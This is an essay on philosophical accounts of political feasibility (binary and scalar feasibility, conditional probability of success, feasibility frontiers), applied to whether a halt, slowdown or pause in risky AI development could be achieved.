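# Degrees of political feasibility and how to weigh unlikely but safer alternatives to risky AI

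## The claim that safer alternatives to risky AI are infeasible

Political feasibility concerns what people, governments and institutions could bring about, not whether it would be good. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Political Feasibility*, start from the rough definition that a state of affairs is feasible if we could actually bring it about. Political discussion of a proposal, such as open borders or universal nuclear disarmament, often stops once someone calls it infeasible. Philosophers gave this objection little sustained attention until fairly recently. They now disagree about what it means, whether feasibility comes in degrees, and what a low degree of feasibility implies for what we ought to do.

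Much of the dispute over advanced AI is about whether safer alternatives are feasible. Risky AI is advanced AI whose development carries a real chance of catastrophe for people who did not agree to the risk. A safer alternative is a course that would carry less risk of catastrophe if achieved, such as a halt or slowdown agreed between states. Many people who build risky AI, or defend building it, concede the danger but argue that the safer alternatives are not really available.

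### The necessity claim

One argument for developing risky AI is that, although it may cause great harm, the safer alternatives are infeasible. A surgeon makes a similar argument when proposing a dangerous operation on the grounds that the patient may die, but no gentler treatment will work.

1. Advanced AI would bring great benefits, or would avert other disasters.
2. Developing it carries a risk of catastrophe.
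3. No less risky way to those ends is feasible.
4. So the risk is justified.

The necessity claim holds that the risk is justified because the third premise is true. Anyone who makes this claim has already granted the second premise, so it differs from the claim that AI is safe. How much they have granted depends on what counts as a catastrophe and how likely one is. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines a catastrophe as an event, or a set of related events, that kills at least 100 million people or has comparable moral weight. It also gives a reason to think the risk depends on how AI is developed, since developers who race put being first ahead of safety. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) report in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that many experts see around a 10% chance of future AI advances causing human extinction.

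The benefits in the first premise include cures for diseases and faster economic growth, and the disasters include an authoritarian state building the technology first. Both affect what counts as another way "to those ends". A halt, meaning an enforced stop to developing more capable general AI until it can proceed safely, would delay the cures but not give them up for good. That makes it a slower route to the same benefits, except for patients who would die before the cures arrived.

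Even with all three premises in place, the necessity claim still assumes that the benefits of risky AI are worth the risk when no safer alternative is feasible. A surgeon who has no gentler treatment to offer may still do better not to operate if the operation is dangerous enough and the complaint mild enough. Most of the public argument, however, is about whether safer alternatives are feasible. For instance, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

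### The alternatives at issue

Four courses come up again and again:

- **A halt by treaty.** States agree to stop developing more capable general AI, and enforce the stop, as Scher and colleagues propose.
- **A slowdown.** Development goes on, but at a pace that leaves time to make each generation of systems safe.
- **A pause by one country or one company.** A single actor stops and hopes that others will follow, or that the delay will be useful in itself.
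- **Narrow AI in place of general AI.** Developers build systems for particular tasks, such as reading medical scans, and leave alone the systems meant to match people at most intellectual work.

A slowdown is easy to confuse with a halt, but some people support only a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei asks companies to take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and to let outside evaluators confirm that they have, but says this does not mean halting model training. In a similar spirit, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs have signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing development, in case that becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026).

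The alternatives also differ in who would have to act, and so in what it would mean to call them infeasible. A company can pause its own research, but critics object that pausing alone would achieve too little. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes labs that agree a slowdown may be needed, though none can risk slowing down alone. According to Fudan University's summary of Anthropic's reasoning, a laboratory that stops while its competitors advance falls behind, technically and commercially, without achieving its wider safety aims. Countries face a similar problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports Amodei's view that the US should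 pause only if China does too.

A pause by one company is the easiest alternative to carry out but would do the least, while a joint halt would do the most but needs rivals to agree. Anyone who says "the safer alternatives are infeasible" should therefore specify which one they mean. Evidence against a joint halt does not count against a pause by one company, and whether a joint halt is feasible or effective is a separate question from whether a lone pause would do little.

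### What "infeasible" can mean

The third premise has at least three readings, and the argument changes with each of them.

Suppose first that "infeasible" means *impossible*. If nobody could bring about a halt, whatever they did, then a halt is not an alternative, and arguing for one is pointless. The necessity claim gets its force from this reading, but the reading is hard to reconcile with the obstacles that people name. Geo News' *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026) lists competition, the reluctance of the US government and geopolitics. These are serious, but governments and companies have changed course despite similar obstacles before.

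A more modest claim is that a halt or slowdown is *unlikely to succeed if tried*. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks a slowdown might be harder to negotiate than the Cold War's nuclear weapons treaties. That may well be right, but the superpowers did conclude those treaties, so a slowdown could be harder to negotiate and still have some chance of success. On this reading, the third premise is true only if "feasible" means "likely enough", and the defender of risky AI must explain how likely is enough, and why.

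Others mean that a safer course is *unlikely to be tried*. Even Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, write that the political will for one does not yet exist. But what governments are disposed to do is a poor guide to what they could do. Southwood illustrates the difference in *The feasibility issue*, a survey of the philosophical work, with the example of doing a chicken-dance in front of the boss. Southwood is virtually certain not to do this, but it is feasible.

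Who makes the claim of infeasibility matters a good deal. Southwood imagines a journal editor who sensibly decides not to send a paper to Professor Procrastinate, because Procrastinate will never finish the review in time. If Procrastinate declines the paper for the same reason, we may want to judge that differently, since the delay would be Procrastinate's own doing. A small country with no AI industry is in the editor's position when it plans around the unwillingness of the great powers. A great power that says a halt is infeasible because great powers will not try for one looks more like Procrastinate. It is in effect arguing that it may run the risk because it does not intend to take the safer course.

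The distinction between "unlikely if tried" and "unlikely to be tried" is less clear than this suggests. The philosopher David Wiens objects in *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* that if we assume the relevant people try, we ignore whatever stops them from trying, and many ordinary judgements about feasibility depend on those obstacles. For example, a president who would lose office for proposing a halt faces an obstacle, and assuming that the president tries does not remove it.

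Some claims that an option is infeasible are about what it would sacrifice rather than its chances of happening. Mike Johnson, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said in September 2026 that the United States could not have a moratorium on AI and still keep its edge over China, as Qi reported in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026). His claim rules out only a moratorium that preserves the American lead. Southwood makes a parallel point about people who judge a carbon-neutral economy infeasible when they have shown, at most, that one without higher petrol prices is infeasible. Losing some of the lead might be a good reason to reject a moratorium, but it would not show that a moratorium is infeasible.

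Some philosophers would count that objection as one about feasibility, because they define the feasible as whatever we can achieve without excessive drawbacks. Southwood thinks this definition conflates two questions. We don't deliberate about options that are truly infeasible, but an option with serious drawbacks can still be worth considering if the alternatives have even greater ones. Advocates of a halt believe that continuing AI development has greater drawbacks than stopping.

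### "Ought implies can", and two kinds of feasibility

Infeasibility seems to settle arguments because of a principle from moral philosophy, "ought implies can". If a person lacks the ability or opportunity to do something, it is false that she ought to do it. A bystander who cannot swim has no duty to swim out to a drowning man, though she may well have a duty to shout for help. In the same way, if governments cannot bring about a halt, it is false that they ought to.

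The principle is harder to accept when people have caused their own inability. In one of Southwood's examples, a borrower burns a prized first edition of Newton's *Principia* and so cannot return it. Planning to return it would be wishful thinking, yet dropping the complaint against the borrower seems too lenient. Southwood suggests that feasibility limits the "oughts" we use in deciding what to do, but need not limit those we use in holding people to account. On that view, a government whose earlier choices had made a halt impossible could exclude it from its options and still deserve blame for the lack of a halt.

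The principle uses a yes-or-no notion of "can". Holly Lawford-Smith, in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, calls this **binary feasibility**, which rules options out, and contrasts it with **scalar feasibility**, which comes in degrees and so can rank them. Her example is a vineyard whose grapes will soon go bad. If a fruit-pickers' union is nearby and free to work, it can almost certainly bring in the whole crop. A single picker almost certainly cannot, however hard she works. Someone reluctant to set any chance at exactly zero will give her a tiny one, so she and the union both pass the binary test, and only scalar feasibility distinguishes them.

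Lawford-Smith concludes that the binary notion of feasibility is of little use in politics. We do not want to discard a very good outcome unless we are fairly sure that nobody can achieve it, so the test has to be weak, and a weak test rules out hardly anything that anyone would seriously propose. Other philosophers disagree and give feasibility a larger role as a limit. But if she is right, it is nearly always false to call a halt infeasible in the binary sense, and anyone who calls it infeasible in the scalar sense is making a claim about how likely it is, which is open to discussion.

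Each of the two notions has its own kind of obstacle. A **hard constraint** is a limit that no effort can overcome, such as a law of nature. A **soft constraint** lowers the chance of success but can change. Someone who speaks only English cannot start work tonight as an interpreter at a Portuguese hospital, however hard she tries. This constraint is hard but applies only for a time, because she can enrol in a language class tomorrow. If the hospital also prefers to hire people it already knows, that preference is a soft constraint, because it lowers her odds without reducing them to zero and may change.

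Most soft constraints in politics come from economic systems, political institutions and culture, and they can look immovable to people living under them. Lawford-Smith points out that people who lived under slavery could have asked whether emancipation was feasible, and that we know the answer only because it happened. But successes like emancipation are a biased sample, since plenty of causes that looked hopeless really were. The obstacles to a slowdown that Geo News lists are all soft in this sense, so they could shift, but we can't infer from this how likely they are to do so.

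### Chances and expected values

Reasoning about degrees of feasibility takes two pieces of elementary mathematics. A small dispute over money is enough to show both.

A landlord has wrongly kept a tenant's deposit of £600. The tenant can file a claim in court for a fee of £50, which she will not get back. If she files, she has a one in five chance of recovering the deposit; if she does not, she has none. Her chance of winning *given that she files* is a **conditional probability**, written with a vertical bar that stands for "given":

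P(win | file) = 0.2

Now suppose that she hates paperwork, and that there is only a one in four chance that she will file at all. Her overall chance of getting the money back is

P(win) = P(file) × P(win | file) = 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05

A friend betting on whether the tenant will get her deposit back should use the 5%, but the tenant should use the 20% when deciding whether to file. It would be odd for her to give up because her chances are only 5%, when that figure is lower than 20% only because she is reluctant to file.

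Whether she should file depends on more than the odds. The **expected value** of a choice is the average of its possible results, with each result weighted by its probability. Filing brings her £600 with a probability of 0.2 and costs £50 either way:

0.2 × £600 − £50 = £70

Doing nothing has an expected value of zero, so filing is the better bet, even though she has a four in five chance of losing £50. If the fee were £150, the expected value of filing would be minus £30. Her chance of winning would be the same, but filing would be a mistake, at least if expected value is the right guide.

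Lawford-Smith applies the same thought to politics. An outcome with low scalar feasibility can be worth pursuing if it would be very good, but not if it has no chance at all. There is still much dispute about whether people should follow expected value when the chance is very small and the stakes are enormous, and whether they may do so when most of those who would bear the loss never agreed to the bet.

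Disputes about feasibility already shape proposals about AI. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), by Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rejects Amodei's verdict on pausing. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible. Someone could support that plan while expecting the talks to fail. Someone else could accept the same odds and reject the plan because its drawbacks are too great or its chance of success is too small. If a safer course has perhaps a one in ten chance of success, does that rule it out as an alternative to risky AI, reduce the weight it should carry, or leave the duty to pursue it intact?

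## Feasibility as the chance of success if one tries

A "one in ten chance of a halt" could mean the chance that a halt will happen, or the chance that it would happen if governments tried to bring it about. The second can be much higher, because governments may be very unlikely to try. On the conditional probability account, something is more feasible for an agent the more likely the agent would be to succeed if it tried. Hamlin (2017) calls this account the main line of recent work on feasibility in *Feasibility Four Ways*.

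### Why the feasible is not simply the probable

A simpler view equates what is feasible with what will probably happen. The standard objection is the chicken dance, an example Southwood borrowed from the philosopher David Estlund. *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility* (Carey, 2025) quotes Estlund's instructions for the dance, which are to put your hands up under your arms and thrust your head forward in rhythm. The dance is easy, and people are unlikely to do it in front of their boss only because they don't want to. Estlund adds that the same is true of some things morality might require. If a low probability made an action infeasible, and people were obliged to do only what is feasible, anyone could escape a duty by being determined enough not to fulfill it.

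In *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, Brennan and Southwood (2007) reach their definition of feasibility by rejecting some simpler ones. Logical possibility, they argue, is not enough to make an action feasible. Someone with no medical training could, by extraordinary luck, make exactly the movements a brain operation requires. This would break no law of logic or nature, but it would be odd to call the operation feasible for him. A definition based on probability gives the right answer here, since he would almost certainly fail, but the wrong answer about a father so lazy that he will almost certainly stay in bed with the newspaper instead of going to his daughter's hockey game. Going is feasible for him, because nothing prevents it and it would be neither hard nor expensive.

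The father probably won't try to get to the game but would succeed if he did, whereas the untrained surgeon would fail however hard he tried. Brennan and Southwood therefore understand feasibility as "reasonable probability of success conditional upon trying", for governments and companies as well as individuals. Southwood gives two further examples in a later survey. The Australian government could resettle refugees in Australia, although it is strongly disposed not to try. But it has no reasonable prospect of eradicating recreational drugs, whatever it tries.

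The definition leaves open how high a "reasonable" probability is. Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, uses a minimum of 50%, but would accept a higher or lower one. She also defines "trying" as a sustained attempt, so that nobody can make a task infeasible by giving up early. For example, if two governments gave up on a halt after one meeting, that would not show that a halt was infeasible for them.

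### From tests to formulas

Gilabert and Lawford-Smith offer one test for binary feasibility and another for scalar feasibility. Under the binary test, it is feasible for an agent to bring about an outcome only if doing so is compatible with every hard constraint. Under the scalar test, outcome O1 is more feasible for agent X than outcome O2 is for agent Y if X would be more likely to bring about O1 by trying than Y would be to bring about O2 by trying, given the soft constraints on each agent. The scalar test ranks outcomes but doesn't measure how feasible each one is. For example, it might rank a pause by one company as more feasible than a treaty between two governments.

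Lawford-Smith supplies the numbers in her later paper. She starts from the truism that an outcome is feasible if it can come about through what someone does, and adds conditions until the claim is precise. There must be an agent with an action open to it that gives the outcome some chance. The action must also be open within the relevant period, since a government may be able to do things in twenty years that it cannot do now. And the outcome must last for as long as the proposal requires. In symbols, leaving the timing aside:

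BF(O) if and only if ∃A P(O | A) > 0

BF(O) means that outcome O is feasible in the binary sense, and ∃A means "there is an action A". So an outcome is binary-feasible if some available action gives it a probability above zero. An action is available to an agent if no hard constraint rules it out. For scalar feasibility, the formula is

SF(O) = P(O | max A)

where max A is the best available action, meaning the one that gives O its highest chance.

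Lawford-Smith judges feasibility by the agent's best action, to be charitable about what agents can achieve. Throwing a brick at a window will probably break it, while staring at it almost certainly won't, so we should judge how feasible it is to break the window by the chance that the brick would break it. Likewise, a vague joint statement would not stop anyone from building AI, but we can infer little from that about how feasible a halt is for two governments that could also send inspectors.

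Effort is not part of the formula. Lawford-Smith imagines a husband, Brett, who might rescue his failing marriage by staging the opera that his wife loves most. This would take all his time and resources, but he can do it, so the feasibility of saving the marriage this way depends only on how likely the performance is to work. Betting all one's money on black at a casino is easy, but the chance of doubling it is slightly less than half. Effort still matters to whether Brett *should* stage the opera. In the same way, a halt does not become less feasible for two governments just because it would require great sacrifices, though those sacrifices might be a good reason to reject it.

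### Whose unwillingness counts

An agent's own unwillingness to act does not lower the feasibility score, because the formula assumes the agent takes the action. Lawford-Smith treats other people's unwillingness as a soft constraint, which does lower the score.

Her example concerns emigration from North Korea. It is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to lift the restrictions on leaving the country. It is not very feasible for Australia to take in North Korean immigrants, because Kim would have to lift the restrictions, and he will not do so any time soon. These judgments are consistent because Kim's unwillingness is an obstacle for Australia, but he cannot cite it as an obstacle to his own action.

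Lawford-Smith treats the two differently mainly because she does not want to let agents "off the moral hook". Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, accepts her conclusion but not this argument. Lawford-Smith holds that feasibility is independent of desirability, so Silva thinks she cannot appeal to morality to decide what counts as a constraint on feasibility. Silva instead relies on the view that a person is able to do whatever she would do if she tried, so whether she wants to try does not affect what she is able to do. This seems a better basis for the distinction, because it also covers actions that nobody has a duty to perform, such as the chicken dance.

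There is also a practical reason. Lawford-Smith notes that someone who learns that an outcome is feasible through her own action can use that information to decide whether to act. Learning that it is feasible through someone else's action is much less useful if she has no influence over that person, since it would be foolish to rely on him just because he could do it.

This helps with the president who would lose office for proposing a halt. Silva discusses a similar case, in which members of the US Congress would probably lose their seats if they voted for a health bill that their constituents, donors and party leaders oppose. A senator can still vote for the bill, and though she has to weigh the risk of losing her seat, that risk does not make voting for it less feasible for her. Campaigners need far more time and money than she does to help the bill pass, because they have to change the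 minds of voters and politicians. So a president's fear of losing office makes a halt less feasible for campaigners, but not for the president. Wiens objects to assuming that people try, and prefers an account based on the resources they have.

People often say that an outcome "is feasible" without saying for whom. Lawford-Smith points out that it may be feasible *that* Jonathan run 10 kilometres because Stephanie could force him to, by threatening to spike his vegan meals with dairy products. Whether it is feasible *for* Jonathan depends on what he can do himself. A halt might likewise be feasible only in the sense that one country could coerce another into stopping. Someone who supports a voluntary treaty needs to show instead that both countries could agree to stop and then do so.

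### The same halt from different positions

An example with invented numbers shows how far these judgements can diverge. Suppose that a halt can happen only if two governments both try for one. If they both tried, they would succeed with probability 0.5. The chance that both will try is 0.1. A forecaster would then say:

P(halt) = 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05

This is **predictive feasibility**, the actual chance that something will happen, including the chance that anyone tries. Now suppose that a group of campaigners could raise the chance of both governments trying to 0.12, and that this is the best they can do:

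P(halt | campaign) = 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.06

If we can treat the two governments as one agent, the feasibility of a halt for them is 0.5 on Lawford-Smith's formula, because we assume that they try. For the campaigners it is 0.06, because the governments' reluctance is a soft constraint on what the campaigners can achieve.

A single government would be somewhere in between. If its trying gave a 0.4 chance that the other government would try too, the feasibility of a halt for that government would be 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. People who give different figures may agree on all the facts and differ only about whose position they are taking. This is easy to miss when they say "we". Brennan and Southwood warn that people often say "we ought to" do something when they mean some particular "they". For example, a campaigner who says that "we" have an even chance of securing a halt is talking about the governments.

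The formula measures the chance of an outcome *given* an action, not how much the action changes that chance. Without the campaign, the chance of a halt would be 0.05, so the campaign adds only 0.01. Even an action that has no effect can score well. Suppose a town council passes a resolution in favour of a halt, and neither government ever hears about the resolution. The chance of a halt given the resolution is still 0.05. If a halt were 90% likely anyway, its feasibility for the council would be at least 0.9.

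The tenant who was thinking of suing for her deposit did not face this problem, because she had no chance of getting it back unless she filed a claim. Her chance of success if she filed was therefore also the amount by which filing raised it. In most political cases, people deciding whether to act have to subtract the chance that the outcome would happen without them from the chance that it would happen if they acted.

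The campaigners might also do better to raise the governments' chance of success than their chance of trying. Suppose that, instead of lobbying, they could fund research on how to check that data centres comply with a halt, and that this would raise the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.7 if both governments tried. The overall chance of a halt would then be 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, an increase of 0.02, which is twice the increase from lobbying. The research also makes a halt more feasible for the governments, whereas lobbying only makes them more likely to try.

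A conditional probability can mislead here, because an action can be a sign of success without causing it. If campaigns tend to start when governments are already leaning towards a treaty, treaties will be more common where there have been campaigns, even if the campaigns had no effect. Lawford-Smith mentions that decision theorists have had problems with conditionals, and that she could replace the conditional probability in her formula with a counterfactual, a claim about what *would* happen if the agent acted. Campaigners seem to need the counterfactual.

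### People who cannot bring themselves to try

Hamlin remarks that the conditional probability account shifts many of the difficulties about feasibility onto the idea of "trying". One of them is that some people may be unable to try. Southwood imagines that the swimmer Michael Phelps has a pathological phobia of jellyfish, and that someone is drowning at a beach with harmless jellyfish in the water. Phelps would easily save the person if he tried, but because of his phobia there is no prospect of his trying. The account seems to imply that the rescue is feasible for him, which many people find hard to believe.

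A defender of the account could reply that Phelps is able to save the swimmer, and that we think otherwise only because he is unable to *bring himself* to do it. Southwood and Gilabert (2016) argue in *Ability and Volitional Incapacity* that, depending on how the defender develops it, this reply either fails to solve the problem or solves it only by exposing the account to other counterexamples, in which people are able to do something without meeting the account's condition for ability.

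Stemplowska proposes to repair this account by separating people who are unable to try from people who are merely unwilling. Her test is whether any conceivable incentive would get them to try, even one that nobody could actually offer, such as immortality. An action is feasible, roughly, if some incentive would make the agent likely to try it and likely to succeed. Suppose someone normally cannot make herself approach a spider but would do it if her child's happiness were at stake. Stemplowska concludes that approaching the spider was always feasible for her, and that she normally just doesn't think it worth the effort. By contrast, someone dying of exhaustion may reach a point where no incentive would get her to stay awake.

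The test needs an exception for moral convictions. Perhaps no incentive would make most people commit murder, but murder is still feasible for them. Stemplowska therefore asks whether an incentive would get them to act if they did not think the action was wrong. *The incentives account of feasibility* (Stemplowska 2020) defends a later version of this account against Estlund's, which also assumes that the agent tries. She thinks Estlund's account counts too many actions as feasible.

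Silva doubts that political philosophers need to worry much about people who cannot try. Silva cites evidence that most heroin addicts can find the motivation to stop without clinical help. If they can, a voter can surely try not to vote for a racist politician. A victim of an armed robbery might be so paralysed by fear that she cannot try to do anything, but such cases have little to do with politics.

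Governments that decline to seek a halt do not look much like Phelps either. A government that keeps developing AI because it fears falling behind would presumably try for a halt if it had proof that its rival would stop too. Perhaps nobody can provide that proof now, but it is a conceivable incentive, so on Stemplowska's test the government is unwilling rather than unable to try. Campaigners, however, need incentives that somebody can actually offer.

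Fanatics are a more awkward case for the incentives account. Stemplowska considers someone who has only ever wanted one thing and whom no incentive could persuade to give it up. She accepts that it is not feasible for this person to stop, though she thinks such people are hard to imagine. On this account, stopping would be infeasible for a developer this single-minded about building the most powerful AI, but feasible for a less committed rival who would stop for enough money. The fanatic would then have the better excuse for continuing, which seems wrong.

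### Groups that form no single agent

The example above gave a figure of 0.5 for "the two governments together", but they may not count as an agent. Lawford-Smith counts a group as an agent if it has a way of making decisions that lets it coordinate its members, as a union does. She does not count uncoordinated collections of people, and does not assume that they try. If two rival governments are just a collection, then 0.5 is not the feasibility of a halt for any agent. The highest figure for an agent in the example would then be 0.2, for a government that tries without knowing whether the other will.

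Stemplowska shows that the conditional account goes wrong if it assumes that any group can try. If everyone in the world who can touch their own nose tried to do so next Tuesday, they would very likely succeed. On a simple version of the account, this would be more feasible than a football team's plan to score a goal, which might fail through bad luck or lack of skill. We would also have to prefer a policy of everyone treating each other with kindness to a reform of UN peacekeeping as a way of securing world peace. Yet billions of people have no way of deciding together to do such things.

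Stemplowska's solution is to also require that the members of the group be in a position to know how to carry out the joint action, or at least to know that it requires something from each of them. She imagines two people in separate rooms, each with a row of 1,000 numbered buttons. They can save someone's life by pressing the same number, but they can't communicate. If they choose at random, their chance of success is one in a thousand, and she thinks saving the life is not feasible for them. With only two buttons each, they would have an even chance, and she allows that it might then be feasible.

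Knowledge matters for individuals too. The untrained surgeon is physically able to make the right movements. If those movements count as his best available action, Lawford-Smith's formula implies that a successful operation is highly feasible for him. Silva defends her against this sort of objection by reading "available" more narrowly, so that the agent normally needs the relevant skill as well as the capacity and the opportunity to use it. For a halt, the best available action would then be the best plan that governments know how to carry out, or could work out in time. A treaty that would be certain to succeed wouldn't make a halt more feasible if nobody could think of it.

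Another of Estlund's examples, which Stemplowska discusses, is closer to the position of two rival governments. A patient will die without surgery. Slice could make the incision and Patch could stitch it up, but an incision without stitches would only make the death agonising. Each doctor will go golfing whatever the other does. Slice should not cut, because Patch will not be there to stitch, and Patch would have nothing to stitch, because Slice will not cut. Many people feel that something has gone morally wrong, but it is hard to say who has done wrong.

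Stemplowska's answer depends on whether the doctors can communicate. If they can't, and each has good reason to think the other will be absent, then saving the patient is not feasible and neither has failed to do what morality required. But if Slice had a way to bring Patch to the operating table, she would be wrong to go golfing. Two governments that each refuse to stop because the other won't are like the doctors in some ways, but they can talk to each other. By Stemplowska's reasoning, a government that has a way to change its rival's mind but hasn't used it cannot use the rival's refusal as an excuse. It would have a better excuse if the rival had turned down a serious offer.

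Southwood thinks the difficulty with groups may be more fundamental. If feasibility is always feasibility for an agent, then claims about what is feasible for a group that is not an agent are either false or neither true nor false. We could reinterpret them as claims about the group's members, but each member may be able to do her part even though it is doubtful that they can work together. Many of the most important political questions are about whether a divided collection of people could become more unified.

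Some outcomes may also not depend on anyone trying to bring them about. Southwood suggests that the only realistic prospect for democracy in Equatorial Guinea might be the gradual evolution of institutions that social norms then sustain. A slowdown in AI could conceivably happen similarly, if insurers, regulators and companies each became more cautious for their own reasons. The conditional probability account would be of little use in judging the feasibility of that kind of slowdown. It is better suited to a treaty, which governments would have to pursue deliberately.

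### Blame and strategy

Carey argues that looking for a single account of feasibility is a mistake, because people use judgements about feasibility for several purposes. One is to allocate blame, often after something has failed. For this purpose we should assume that the agent tries, since someone who failed only because she did not bother to try has no excuse. Another is to choose a strategy, and for this Carey thinks we should use the actual chance of success, which depends on how likely people are to try.

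Carey illustrates this with activists who want to abolish the death penalty. They have good reason to believe that appeals to human dignity will not persuade enough voters, and that complaints about the cost of executions will work much better. It would be irresponsible to ignore this when planning their campaign. They can still hold that the voters could have supported abolition for the sake of human dignity, and blame them for not doing so. The activists cannot feasibly make the voters vote for the right reasons, even though it is feasible for the voters to do so.

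Carey argues that blame tracks feasibility even when people can no longer act as they should, because it was once feasible for them to do so. Southwood's borrower might seem to be a counterexample, since he burned the *Principia* and so could not return it, but we blame him because he could have kept the book safe. If a government made a halt impossible by racing ahead for years, on Carey's view we should ask what was feasible for it before the race began.

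Lawford-Smith's formula already gives the activists most of what they need to choose a strategy, since it treats the voters' motives as a soft constraint. Carey goes further, holding that agents sometimes need to predict their own motives. Someone who tends to give up on demanding goals has reason to take this into account, perhaps by finding a gym partner who will make it harder to quit. Governments have even more reason to do this, because the ministers who agree to a halt may be out of office within a few years. Those ministers might sensibly assume that their successors will be less committed, and write penalties for withdrawal into the treaty.

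Carey admits that using several notions of feasibility means people have to be clear about which one they mean. Suppose one of the two governments in the example defends its decision not to seek a halt by saying that the chance of a halt is only 0.05. That figure is so low partly because the government itself is unlikely to try. If we want to know whether to blame it, the relevant figure is 0.2, which leaves out its own reluctance but includes its rival's. The campaigners should not use 0.2 or 0.5 when they ask donors for money, because their lobbying can raise the chance of a halt from 0.05 to 0.06 at most.

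## Feasibility frontiers and how they move

A government trying to bring about a halt would need inspectors, a way to tell what AI chips are doing, officials able to run the scheme, and leaders willing to see it through. The conditional probability account assumes that willingness and measures feasibility by how likely the attempt would be to succeed. Another approach, which comes from economics, treats willingness as one more thing a government may lack, and judges feasibility by whether the government could assemble everything it needs.

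### From furniture to politics

Economists use a production possibility frontier to show which combinations of goods a producer can make with the resources available. Suppose a carpenter works 40 hours a week, and a table takes her four hours and a chair one. If T is the number of tables and C the number of chairs, she can make any combination for which

4T + C ≤ 40

Five tables and 20 chairs would take all her time, so that combination lies on the frontier. Eight tables and 20 chairs would take 52 hours, so that combination lies outside it. Once she is on the frontier, she has to make four fewer chairs for each extra table. A better saw would move the frontier outwards, but she would have to make less furniture now to get it.

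In *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, Wiens (2014) extends this idea from goods to social and political arrangements. He counts institutions and motivation as resources, along with money and technology. People can convert some resources into others, as when a government uses its institutions to cultivate public support. They can also invest resources, for instance by reforming an agency now so that it copes better with later problems. Conversions have limits, and resources used for one aim can't be used for another. The **feasibility frontier** is the limit of what people can achieve with the resources they have or could build up.

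The people carrying out a plan must also be able to meet all its requirements together. Wiens imagines a reform that needs 12 units of institutional capacity, 20 of motivation, 5 of technology and $15 million. A country might be able to reach each figure separately but not all at once. Similarly, a president might have enough support in the legislature to pass a law on AI chips or to ratify a treaty, but not to do both.

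To make this precise, Wiens uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could go. He describes a world at a given time by four features:

w = ⟨r, v, c, s⟩

Here r is the stock of resources, v the ways of converting them, c the causal processes by which people use resources to change society, and s the social and political state of affairs. A world is accessible if it matches the actual world in all four respects now, however it develops afterwards. So a halt by 2035 is feasible only if it happens in at least one accessible world.

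This is a stricter test than Lawford-Smith's binary one, which excludes only what hard constraints rule out. Wiens thinks there are also hard limits on the money, institutions and culture that people can build up, though it may be impossible to say where those limits are. He adds that ordinary speakers use "infeasible" in his stricter way. For example, when Goodluck Jonathan, then president of Nigeria, said that free trade across Africa was not feasible by 2017, he did not mean that it would break a law of nature.

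### Motivation as a resource

Wiens counts motivation as a resource because people can achieve only what they can bring themselves to do. He quotes Prodipto Ghosh, a former Indian civil servant, who said it was not feasible for India to go beyond voluntary cuts in greenhouse gases, because doing more would constrain growth. Wiens reads Ghosh as treating India's reluctance as a limit on what India could do. The conditional probability account does not allow reluctance to count as such a limit.

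Wiens argues that even good people can lack the motivation to cooperate if the stakes are high and they have no assurance that others will do their part, so citing a lack of motivation isn't always an excuse like Professor Procrastinate's. He thinks the breakdown of economic cooperation between the world wars was probably an example. Two governments that would each stop developing AI if they could trust the other may be in the same position.

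The constraint excludes only what people are incapable of choosing, so the chicken dance is still feasible even though people are unlikely to choose it. Motivation can also grow. If reliable chip monitoring would give two rival governments the assurance they lack, then funding research on it converts money into technology and technology into motivation. Their present reluctance would therefore not put a halt outside the frontier.

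Southwood objects that Wiens defines motivational resources by people's *capacity* to be motivated, which is very close to what an account of feasibility is supposed to explain. Someone who is unsure whether it is feasible for Michael Phelps to swim past the jellyfish will be just as unsure whether he has the capacity to want to.

### Ten lotteries in a day

Wiens offers only a necessary condition for feasibility, so something that meets it may still be infeasible. Southwood's example is winning ten different lotteries in a single day. Nothing about anyone's present resources rules this out, so there is an accessible world in which it happens, but nobody would call it feasible.

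Wiens agrees that an outcome is not feasible if it would take a fluke. In *"Actual" Does Not Imply "Feasible"*, Southwood and Wiens argue that people sometimes bring about infeasible outcomes through luck. They use this point against appeals to history, like Lawford-Smith's remark about emancipation, that assume whatever happened must have been feasible beforehand. They do not claim that abolition was a fluke, only that the fact that it happened does not rule this out. An advocate of a halt who cites abolition or a past arms treaty therefore needs to explain how it came about and whether similar means would work on AI.

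Even so, people can have a duty to try something that takes luck to achieve. Gilabert (2017), in *Justice and Feasibility*, imagines a psychopath who will kill your son unless you draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled deck on your first try, a one in 52 chance. It would be strange to say that you are able to draw the jack, or that you are obliged to, but you are surely obliged to pick a card. Picking a card has no downside, though, and the case would be harder if trying put somebody else in danger.

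### Ideals as targets

Wiens uses his account to criticise the view that political philosophers should describe an ideal society for reformers to aim at. Suppose reformers ought to bring about the best society they can reach. If the ideal society lies inside the frontier, it is the best they can reach, but if it lies outside, they have no particular reason to think that the best route open to them leads towards it. So they first need to know roughly where the frontier is.

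Wiens doubts that anyone can know this beyond the medium term. There are too many variables, the effects of reforms compound, and early choices can close off later ones.

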